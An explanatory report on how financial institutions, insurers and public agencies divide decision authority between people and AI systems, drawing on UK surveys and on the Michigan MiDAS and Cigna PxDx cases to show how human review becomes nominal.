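# Who decides when decisions are automated: how banks, insurers, health payers and public agencies allocate authority between people and AI systems

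## What does it mean for an AI system to hold the authority to decide?

Decision authority is the power to settle what happens in a case, rather than to advise on it or carry out the result. Banks, insurers, health payers and public agencies have traditionally given that power to people in named posts, such as loan officers, claims examiners and benefits caseworkers. Many of these institutions now process cases with AI systems. These include statistical models that score applications and AI agents that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal using software tools. A person still settles the case in some arrangements, but in others the system's output settles it and a person learns of the outcome only afterwards, if at all.

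Who holds the authority to decide matters most for consequential decisions, those that materially affect a person's money, health, work, benefits or legal position. Examples include declining a mortgage, refusing to pay for an operation, stopping a transfer and cutting a benefit. The line between consequential and clerical decisions is not always clear, because a clerical step such as placing a file in a slow queue can delay an applicant long enough to lose a house purchase.

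An institution is regulated, as the term is used here, when it acts under a licence or a statutory duty, a supervisor can inspect and correct it, and it owes duties to the people it decides about. A bank holds a licence, while a benefits agency usually has none but must follow a statute that sets out whom to pay. The duties to individuals make it a practical problem to establish who holds authority. Han (2026) notes in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* that a financial institution must explain why it declined a loan and, under guidance on model risk, should also show how it produced the decision. Lenders used to do this by pointing to a human underwriter or by re-running a fixed model.

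A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A model approves 5,500 and declines 3,000 without human review, which practitioners call straight-through processing. It refers the other 1,500 to three underwriters, with a suggested outcome for each application. The data, model, rules, queues and people that an application passes through make up the lender's decision pipeline. Applicants see the lender as deciding all 10,000 cases, but it is harder to say who decides them inside the lender.

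### Four levels of authority

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation. Han uses four levels for financial work: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. The second column below lists his entries for credit.

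| Level | What the system does | What a person does | If no person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves credit data | Weighs the data and decides | Nothing happens |
| Recommend | Recommends terms | Chooses the terms and issues them | No decision exists |
| Act with approval | Issues terms once approved | Releases or blocks a finished decision | The application waits |
| Act autonomously | Approves, denies or prices | Monitors, at most | The outcome takes effect |

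"Recommend" and "act with approval" can look the same on an underwriter's screen, but they differ in who writes the decision. When the system recommends, the underwriter still has to write the decision and may choose a different outcome. A system that acts with approval has already written the decision, and the underwriter releases it with a click.

The same software can operate at any of the four levels. Han describes a credit agent that only summarises an applicant's file, leaving the lending decision to a reviewer. If the institution authorises that agent to deny the loan, the agent must operate in a way that lets the institution later explain, audit and review the denial, even though the model has not changed. The level can also differ from one action to the next. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, assigns authority by action, so an actor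 may have permission to propose but not to execute, or to stop work but not to redirect it. The hypothetical lender's model acts autonomously on clear applications and recommends on doubtful ones.

However, a system's level on paper leaves much unclear about who decides in practice. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces that receive identical recommendations. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure from them. A policy document might describe the system's role in both as "recommend". In *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), a recruiting director describes the second arrangement, saying that choosing against the system "feels like the decision that needs defending".

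### Formal and real authority

The standard account of how a proposal can in effect become the decision comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal powers over a board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

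Their model has a superior and a subordinate choosing among several projects that look alike at the start. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth. She succeeds with probability E and he with probability e. At least one project is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than choosing none.

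If the superior learns the payoffs, she picks her own favourite and her formal right has bite. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts, because αB beats both doing nothing and guessing. Her expected gain, before the cost of her effort, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The second term represents the case in which the subordinate has real authority. With probability (1 − E)e, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal because the subordinate has information that she lacks. She could reverse it but has no good reason to. Rubber-stamping is therefore rational in this model and can occur without anyone being lazy or deceived.

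In the model, a small increase in the superior's chance of being informed benefits her at a rate of (1 − αe) times B. If the subordinate knows the payoffs 95 per cent of the time (e = 0.95) and α is 0.9, the return on checking is only 14.5 per cent of B. The superior therefore gains less from checking a subordinate who is better informed and better aligned with her. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and that she reviews urgent decisions less thoroughly.

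A credit model can take the subordinate's place, though imperfectly, since software has no career to advance and makes no effort that a manager could encourage. But rubber-stamping requires only that a proposal rest on information the reviewer has not absorbed, and that absorbing it take time or effort. Both conditions hold when an underwriter opens a file with a suggested outcome. The interests also align only in part, since a model trained to predict missed payments in the first year has a narrower objective than the lender does in making a loan. So a system that cannot sign a contract or hold an office can have real authority over a case while a person keeps the formal right to decide it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model of authority to a principal who chooses whether a person or an AI gets the final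 say.

In straight-through processing, no person approves the system's output, even as a formality. The lender's rules give the output its force. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* argues that machine outputs can acquire authority through organisational rules, although the system does not hold authority as a human role-holder does. A lender delegates authority when it explicitly chooses to let the system decide a defined class of cases and records that choice. Real authority also moves when engineers merely connect the score to the next step and nobody records a choice.

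People's beliefs about a system can also give it authority. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that people who think a system is more competent than they are may begin to defer to it, which gives it an informal authority that no rule confers. This deference is distinct from obligation, since an employee may have to follow a system she distrusts.

One objection is that authority belongs only to the people behind the system. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) develops a version of this from Max Weber's sociology. It argues that an AI agent pursues whatever objective its makers configure and has no interest of its own in gathering power, so the gap between formal authority and actual control now lies with the people who design and configure the agent. The work offers this argument as an analogy, but it draws attention to people who are easily left off an organisation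 chart.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026), which is about systems software, distinguishes occupancy, meaning who executes a decision, from revision authority, meaning who may change the thing that executes it. In lending, the model would occupy the decision on each application, and the committee that can move the cut-off score would have revision authority. Even a very small revision can change a decision. In an experiment on credit data, Han found that a routine model refresh shifted one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the policy threshold, so the new model did not reproduce the old denial. Whoever installs such a refresh in a working pipeline changes the outcome for people whose files they have never opened.

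Still, saying that the committee decides each case stretches the meaning of "decide". Its members set a cutoff without knowing which applicants will meet it, and they would have to run the model to find out the result for any particular applicant. It seems more accurate to say that they hold authority over the rule, while the system holds real authority over the case.

### Capability, access and accountability

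An AI system's authority to decide is distinct from its ability to do so, though discussions of AI often confuse the two. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, grades them on separate scales. It compares AI systems to employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need approval first. Under the framework, a system's capability limits how much autonomy it can have, and the organisation decides how much to allow within that limit by assessing risk, reversibility and accountability.

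The ceiling makes sense for agents that plan their own steps, but it fits lending less well, because even a simple model can have a lot of authority there. On the scale that Zheng and colleagues propose, a plain forecasting model ranks lowest and should run only when a person calls on it. Yet an equally simple model can decide thousands of loan applications a month, because the rules around it convert each score into an outcome.

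Technical access, meaning the data a system can read and the records it can change, is also separate from authority. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats it as its own dimension and gives examples from public administration. One agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to a dashboard without anyone directing it, but it cannot alter any official record. Another can update a database or dispatch a formal notice, but only when an operator triggers each step. The second agent has far more access than the first but no authority to decide anything. A system can also have authority without write access, as when a credit model outputs a number and a clerk copies the result by hand into a loan ledger that the model isn't connected to. A security review that lists system permissions would miss that authority.

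Lee and colleagues define authority by who issues the consequential decision, and accountability by who must justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences. They interviewed 16 workers in the United States, and the two were most clearly separate among the five who worked in finance. Automated underwriting systems approved or denied loans, and bank staff told the customers. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical or insurance trouble or a natural disaster. Their experience suggested that the system had missed something in these cases, but the system gave them little means to register an exception. Interviews with five people can't show how common this is, but they do show that a worker can be accountable for a decision without real authority over it, and without much formal authority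 either.

An institution may also name an accountable owner, a person who answers to the board and the regulator for a system's decisions. That person, too, may never have seen the disputed case.

### In the loop and on the loop

Two engineering terms describe a person's role in relation to an automated system. A human is "in the loop" when they must approve each case before it takes effect, and "on the loop" when they monitor the system and can intervene but do not approve each case. Safin and Balta illustrate both. A human is in the loop when an agent prepares a complete case file and waits for an official to sign off before it writes to the record. A human is on the loop when compliance checks run from end to end and a supervisor reviews the exceptions they flag.

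The "approver" and "observer" roles in Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, are close to these, but their approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition that calls for approval. That is looser than approving every case, and an institution that describes such an arrangement as "human in the loop" claims more human control than it has.

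Both phrases describe formal authority, meaning a position in the workflow. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* says that for approval to have substance, the person must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Here, overriding means that a person replaces the system's proposed outcome with another. Feng and colleagues list preventing disengaged users and meaningless approvals as an open problem.

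Monitoring has its own weakness, which Aghion and Tirole's model of contingent delegation explains. The subordinate starts a project without asking, and the superior may evaluate it later and stop it. She steps in only when the loss from letting the project run exceeds the loss she would take by stopping it, so she lets smaller errors stand even when she has noticed them. How much she would lose by stopping it depends on the action. Safin and Balta stress that who authorised an action has no bearing on whether anyone can undo it. A lender can correct a draft offer in a minute, but once it has paid out the loan, the person on the loop is supervising a completed action.

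### Who decides at the hypothetical lender

The system has real authority over each of the 5,500 approvals, while the lender keeps formal authority and is bound by the resulting contracts. Few of these applicants will ever ask who granted their loan. A manager on the loop may watch the default rate, but that rate describes the portfolio as a whole, and she sees it months after the loans are approved.

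The same mechanism produces the 3,000 declines, but these applicants have lost something and may want reasons, and the employee who answers them did not make the decision. Errors are also harder to find among declines. A bad approval eventually leads to missed payments, but the lender never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid.

The underwriters have formal authority over all 1,500 referrals and real authority over some. An underwriter who works through the bank statements and reaches her own view has both. If she accepts the system's suggestion because the queue is long, she has only formal authority, and the system has real authority. The two cases can look identical on the record, since both end in agreement. Aghion and Tirole propose counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals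 they expect to be rejected. Software does not, so the count is somewhat more reliable for a model than for a junior colleague. A low count is still ambiguous, because underwriters also agree with suggestions that are right. Whether the law would treat the suggested outcome as the decision is a separate question, with its own tests.

The model's score also determines which applications reach an underwriter, and no underwriter chose the cutoff. Even if the three underwriters read every file carefully, they can decide only the cases that the pipeline sends them.

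## How many decisions do regulated institutions already leave to AI?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed the British financial firms they supervise about AI four times since 2019. In the two latest surveys, they asked how far AI systems act without a person, and both times the figure for the highest level of autonomy was 2 per cent. The 2024 survey counted use cases, meaning separate applications of AI within a firm, while the 2026 survey counted firms that had AI agents at each level of autonomy. Neither survey counted decisions, so the 2 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many decisions AI systems settle.

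### The British surveys of 2024 and 2026

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The rest included lenders, investment firms and payment companies. Three-quarters of the firms already used AI. They reported that 55 per cent of their use cases involved some degree of automated decision-making and that 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The survey also had a "semi-autonomous" category for systems that make a range of decisions on their own but are designed to involve human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones.

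The size of the semi-autonomous group is unclear. The report gives it as "24% of those", which literally means 24 per cent of the 55 per cent, or about 13 per cent of all use cases. But the figure for fully autonomous systems is a share of all use cases, so the 24 per cent may be one too. On either reading, more than a quarter of all use cases had some automated decision-making but did not fit any category that the report names. Presumably these systems did part of the deciding and left the rest to staff.

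Its successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. The technology news site DIGIT, in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), reported that 196 firms responded and that 105 of them completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105 firms, 80 per cent had deployed agents. The levels of autonomy overlap, since one firm can run several kinds of agent:

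| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The two figures of 2 per cent measure different things, so they don't show that nothing changed between 2024 and 2026. The first is a share of all AI use cases, including long-established credit and fraud models. The second amounts to about two firms and covers only agents. A lender whose credit model declines applicants without review could truthfully report having no autonomous agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that changes in the respondents and the questions make comparison with 2024 difficult, and that the results describe the participating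 firms rather than the whole sector.

The mix of systems also shifted. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17 per cent of use cases. In 2026, generative AI accounted for 56 per cent of the systems that firms reported, and their most widely deployed agents were for office productivity and coding. Adding ten writing assistants lowers the share of a bank's systems that make decisions, even if its credit model decides as many applications as before.

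Any percentage of systems also depends heavily on a few large firms. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that the top ten respondents accounted for 43 per cent of all reported systems and 62 per cent of high-materiality systems, where the most is at stake. Percentages of firms, by contrast, count a small credit broker the same as a high-street bank.

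### Use cases and decisions

Counting AI systems does not show how many decisions they make, as the hypothetical lender illustrates. Suppose it has nine AI use cases, the median in the 2024 survey. One is the credit model, and the other eight summarise documents or answer questions from staff. The credit model fits the survey's definition of "semi-autonomous" because it decides many cases itself and involves people in the ambiguous ones. The lender would therefore report one semi-autonomous use case and no fully autonomous ones, although no person looks at 8,500 of its 10,000 monthly loan decisions.

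Payment screening can involve far more decisions. A bank's fraud model that checks 20 million payments a month and refers one in a thousand to an analyst would also count as a single semi-autonomous use case. Yet it would settle as many cases in 20 minutes as the lender's credit model does in a month. Counting decisions alone would also mislead, because releasing an ordinary card payment matters far less than refusing a mortgage. A good measure would count decisions and weight them by what is at stake, but neither British survey did this.

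Real systems vary in scale just as widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026), a review of research and company disclosures, cites Bank of America's statement that its customer assistant, Erica, had passed three billion client interactions. Most of those were probably routine enquiries rather than decisions, but a survey of use cases could count Erica the same as a tool that a dozen lawyers use. Sisodia also takes the 2024 finding on full autonomy as consistent with the view that institutions automate pieces of work faster than they delegate final responsibility. That view may be true, but a count of use cases is weak evidence for it, because the hypothetical lender would add nothing to the 2 per cent.

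Firms in the 2024 survey rated 62 per cent of their AI use cases as low in materiality, 22 per cent as medium and 16 per cent as high. Materiality covered factors such as financial exposure, the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. A wrongly frozen account can be disastrous for one family without affecting the rating. The report gives autonomy and materiality separately, so readers can't tell whether the fully autonomous systems were approving loans or sorting email.

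All these figures come from firms describing their own systems, which they do not always understand well. In 2024, 46 per cent of firms that used or planned to use AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, while 34 per cent claimed a complete one. The Bank of England attributed this largely to systems from outside suppliers, which made up a third of use cases, up from 17 per cent in 2022. By 2026 the share had reached 39 per cent, and 53 per cent among high-materiality systems. According to Lewis Silkin, 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did so for third-party systems. A firm without that understanding may be repeating what the supplier told it when it reports how autonomous a third-party system is.

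Even accurate answers about autonomy would mostly describe design, leaving open whether the people who receive a semi-autonomous system's referrals really decide them.

Firms may also leave AI systems out of their answers to regulators. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 92 per cent of whom knew of at least one large language model that staff at their bank had developed or were running outside formal governance. A bank that answers a regulator's questionnaire from its official inventory will miss such models. The research firm FT Longitude produced the survey with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. The exact percentage deserves some caution because SAS sells risk and compliance software and therefore has an interest in finding gaps in governance.

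### Differences between functions

Surveys seldom report how much autonomy AI has in each function, and the available figures measure only how widely firms use it. In the 2024 British survey, 33 per cent of firms used AI to detect fraud, and another 31 per cent expected to within three years. Sisodia describes a shift in fraud and anti-money-laundering teams, where staff now set thresholds and investigate exceptions instead of reviewing every item. The system then decides on every transaction below the threshold, leaving staff to decide only what to do about the rest.

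Compliance alerts work similarly. An alert only prompts someone to look at a case, but the monitoring system in effect decides the cases it doesn't flag, because those usually go no further. In 2024 risk and compliance was among the areas with the most high-materiality use cases, and outside suppliers provided 64 per cent of its AI applications.

Of the 300 banks in the FT Longitude survey, 299 used AI in credit and risk decisions, but that use could be anything from fetching an applicant's records to refusing the loan. In the same survey, 76 per cent of respondents expected autonomous credit and risk decisions at scale by 2031, though their banks may change course. Sisodia notes that lending also depends on "soft" information, such as what a relationship manager knows about a business, and argues that the more a decision depends on it, the stronger the case for keeping people involved. If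 banks follow that reasoning, decisions without human review should be more common in standard consumer loans than in lending to companies.

In the 2024 survey, 95 per cent of the 19 insurers that responded used AI, the highest share of any sector. General insurance accounted for 10 per cent of all reported use cases, and many of these, as in compliance, had high materiality. That business area includes pricing and underwriting as well as claims, so the figure does not show how many claims AI systems pay or reject on their own. The British surveys cover only financial firms, so they provide no information about AI's role in welfare benefits or other public decisions.

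JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater say they do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a November 2026 *Financial Times* report described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). But finance has used algorithms for quantitative trading for decades, as Sisodia notes. Both can be true if "AI" means newer systems built on language models and not older programs that place orders by formula. The same narrow usage may also leave out much automated credit scoring, in which case the systems with the most authority are often older ones that people no longer call AI.

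### Agents in live use

Estimates of the share of financial institutions that use AI agents range from 13 to 80 per cent. The figures below come from the British survey, the one by FT Longitude and four others. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, published one of the four, which CIO Dive cites. Hong Kong's securities regulator ran another, which the news site HK01 covered in *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The research centre of the Hong Kong Academy of Finance commissioned a third, which HK01 covered in *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised the fourth, a global survey, in *An eye on AI in financial services*.

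| Survey | Respondents | Agents in use | Related finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 105 UK firms | 80% | 14% plan to deploy them within a year |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026 | Financial services firms | 62% | 93% of these give agents autonomy |
| FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 2026 | 300 banking leaders in 31 countries | 41% | 82% use generative AI for decision-making |
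| Hong Kong securities regulator, July–August 2026 | 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates | 30% | 25% are running pilots |
| Global survey summarised by Burges Salmon | Financial services firms | 21% beyond the pilot stage | Over half are experimenting |
| Hong Kong Academy of Finance, January–July 2026 | Hong Kong financial institutions | 13% | 56% plan to adopt them |

Much of the spread probably comes from what each survey counted. A British bank whose programmers use a coding agent counts towards the 80 per cent, while the Hong Kong regulator asked about agents in business operations. The global survey separated live use from trials, and Burges Salmon suggests that most of the 21 per cent are financial technology companies. These companies' products have regulatory rules and risk limits built in, so that firms can trust them with more autonomy in repetitive, well-defined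 tasks.

The surveys appear to disagree most about autonomy, but the two furthest apart may be describing similar practices under different definitions. The Cloud Security Alliance's figures imply that 58 per cent of financial firms have given agents some autonomy. In Britain, only 2 per cent of firms have given agents broad autonomy, but others have agents that act within rules or need approval only for certain actions. Depending on how far those groups overlap, between 46 and 70 per cent of the British respondents had an agent that did more than support decisions, a range that includes the Alliance's figure.

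Few of these agents appear to make consequential decisions. In the British survey, 16 per cent of firms used agents for automated customer communications, and 34 per cent either did so or planned to. No more than 9 per cent used agents, or planned to over the following year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, also considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited so far.

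The 9 per cent figure may not count agents that affect a case without approving it, for instance by ranking alerts or assembling a new customer's file. Institutions in Hong Kong are prioritising agents for this kind of internal, process-heavy work, including identity checks and money-laundering controls. More than 70 per cent of those in the Academy of Finance study were interested in exploring agents for customer onboarding, or for transaction monitoring and fraud detection, within three to five years.

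## How does a system come to decide without anyone choosing that it should?

Matthew Arthurs, a programme manager who has worked in insurance technology, claims in Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Decision Rights Should AI Have?* that most insurers using AI never explicitly decide which decisions the model makes. They approve the supplier, budget, timetable and model-risk review. Whoever happens to be configuring the rules engine then sets the boundary between machine and human decisions, one workflow at a time. Arthurs offers no data to show that most insurers work this way, but the process he describes is plausible because several ordinary changes to a decision pipeline can transfer authority to a system while looking like technical settings.

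### Cut-offs and defaults

A credit score becomes a decision when someone attaches a cut-off to it. Suppose the hypothetical lender first bought its model to inform its underwriters, who read every file with a score from 0 to 1,000 beside it. They complained about wasting time on hopeless applications, so an analyst set the workflow software to decline anything below 580. The model had not changed since the lender validated it, and the cut-off was one field on a settings page. But the lender now declined 3,000 applicants a month without anyone reading their files. When one company produces the score and another sets the cut-off, each can say that the other decides. This problem reached the EU's highest court in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

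A workflow also needs a rule for closing cases when nobody acts. The lender might decline any applicant who has not uploaded payslips within ten days. The employee who picks the ten days is thinking about the backlog and probably sees the setting as routine administration. But the rule decides the case of every applicant whose email was lost or who spent those days in hospital, and the employee can't know in advance how many there will be.

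### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan attached a default of this kind to accusations of fraud. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives the aims as greater efficiency, less fraud and more revenue. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), and called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules:

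1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages that employers reported and the benefits that people claimed.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even when the claimant denied any intent.
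4. It issued notices of the finding, with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded the money and then intercepted tax refunds. The agency could go on to garnish wages.

The agency used MiDAS to make findings of intentional fraud, but the system had no programming that could establish intent. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not answer it. A year later the agency, using MiDAS, found that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. That was careless, but it is not evidence that she had lied to obtain benefits.

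Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that a state review of some of them found it wrong 93 per cent of the time. The Ford School repeats the 93 per cent figure, but the completed review gives a better one. According to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state re-examined 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator. The difference between these rates doesn't cleanly measure what human judgement added, because staff could use the same logic trees and the referred cases may already have been different.

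In most of the reversals, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment, but its default had wrongly treated the claimant as intending fraud.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. To settle a federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the old findings, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement in October 2022, though Michigan Public (2022) noted that not everyone the state had wrongly accused would qualify for a share. Bridge Michigan reported that a judge gave final approval 15 months later, and that the state had acknowledged failing to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions. In Cahoo's case, a federal appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity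 in 2023. The opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, does not settle whether the questionnaires and notices violated the constitutional right to due process.

### Data feeds, updates and chains

A data feed can change outcomes even when the decision rules stay the same. Employers in Michigan reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, and the agency sometimes spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging made it look as if she had earned $500 in every week, including those for which she claimed. A conversion that looks like mere formatting thus created the discrepancy that MiDAS was looking for. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017),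 a progress report on cases with some staff involvement, states that averaged quarterly wages featured in 72 per cent of the reversals.

Suppliers' updates can have the same effect. In Han's experiment, a routine model refresh changed one applicant's outcome. An IT team installing an update normally tests whether the software still runs and exchanges data with other systems. Those tests don't show which applicants would now get a different answer, and the people who approved the original model may never hear of the change.

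Authority also moves when one system's output becomes another's input. In MiDAS, a flag led to a questionnaire, the questionnaire to a finding, and the finding to a debt that the software began to collect. A developer who connects findings to collections saves clerks from retyping amounts, but also removes a point at which a clerk might have asked whether the debt was real.

Three researchers at the Santander AI Lab describe the general problem. According to de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, individually valid permissions can combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised. They also show mathematically that every component can pass its own check while the overall result breaks a rule. In their example, each component lowers its estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness when it has less information.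 Leaving out random noise, the score is

score = μ − λs,

where μ is the estimate, s is the uncertainty about it and λ is the weight that the component gives to uncertainty. Let λ be 1 and the cut-off 600. An applicant with an estimate of 640 and an uncertainty of 20 scores 620, so the component approves her. Another applicant has the same estimate but a short credit history, which raises the uncertainty to 60. He scores 580 and gets a refusal. A check that equal scores receive equal treatment passes every time, even though people with short histories win fewer approvals at the same level of creditworthiness. If a second system then uses that score to set credit limits, it inherits the penalty without its owner having chosen one. The example is a proof that this can happen and says nothing about how often it does in real banks.

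### Ranking, exceptions and growing volume

When staff don't have time to review every case, a system that ranks cases decides in practice which ones they investigate, even though it rejects none. Suppose a bank's fraud model raises 500 alerts a day and its analysts have time to read 200. Sorting the alerts by risk is sensible, and the software presents it as a sort order. But the analysts never get to the other 300, because new alerts keep arriving above them.

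Review can also shrink in small steps, each taken for a good reason, until people see only the exceptions. Underwriters at the hypothetical lender once read all 10,000 applications. A manager noticed that they nearly always agreed with the model about the strongest applicants, so she stopped sending them those files. She later extended the exemption, and now no person sees 85 per cent of the applications. She based each exemption on a high rate of agreement, but once underwriters stop reading a group of files, the lender has no disagreements to alert it if the model gets worse at judging that group.

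If underwriters overturn 4 per cent of the 1,500 referrals, people change 60 outcomes a month, or 0.6 per cent of the total. The other 9,940 match what the system proposed, including 1,440 where an underwriter agreed, with or without forming her own view. The system therefore has real authority over between 85 and 99.4 per cent of cases, and the lender's totals aren't enough to narrow that range.

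The three underwriters each work 20 days a month at seven hours a day, a total of 420 hours, or about 17 minutes per referral. If referrals double and the lender hires nobody, each referral gets about eight minutes. An underwriter then has half as long to read the bank statements and reach her own view, even though nobody has changed a policy or a setting. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, are relevant to what she is likely to do.

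The lender could keep 17 minutes for each referred application by referring a narrower band of scores. If applications had doubled to 20,000 and it still referred only 1,500, the share that no person sees would rise from 85 to 92.5 per cent. A manager would probably call this managing the queue. The change is also hard to reverse, because the lender has three underwriters and would need 20 to read even the original 10,000 applications at 17 minutes each.

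### Cigna's PxDx reviews

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes reviewers at the American health insurer Cigna who faced far more claims than they could study. Cigna kept a list, called PxDx for "procedure-to-diagnosis", of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim did not match the list, the system marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employed to review claims. Many states require such a review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

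Former employees said the directors signed off on denials in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 90 doctors working on nothing else for the two months.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials alone shows how little time was available. According to an internal scorecard, one director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 seven-hour days and did nothing else, she had about eight seconds for each claim. Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about these numbers.

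Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that reviews take place after treatment, so a denial affects who pays but does not prevent care. Patients can still be left with a bill. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was billed $350 after a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna rejected his first appeal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, and an outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have gone unchallenged.

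Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and the case depends partly on what counts as a review. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial. Cigna does not mention the patient's medical records there. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

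In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, they had not pointed to specific plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, their claims had never gone through PxDx. He let some of the patients continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, but as Courthouse News noted, a ruling at that stage does not decide who is right. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the timetable the two sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

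### Drift or concealed choice?

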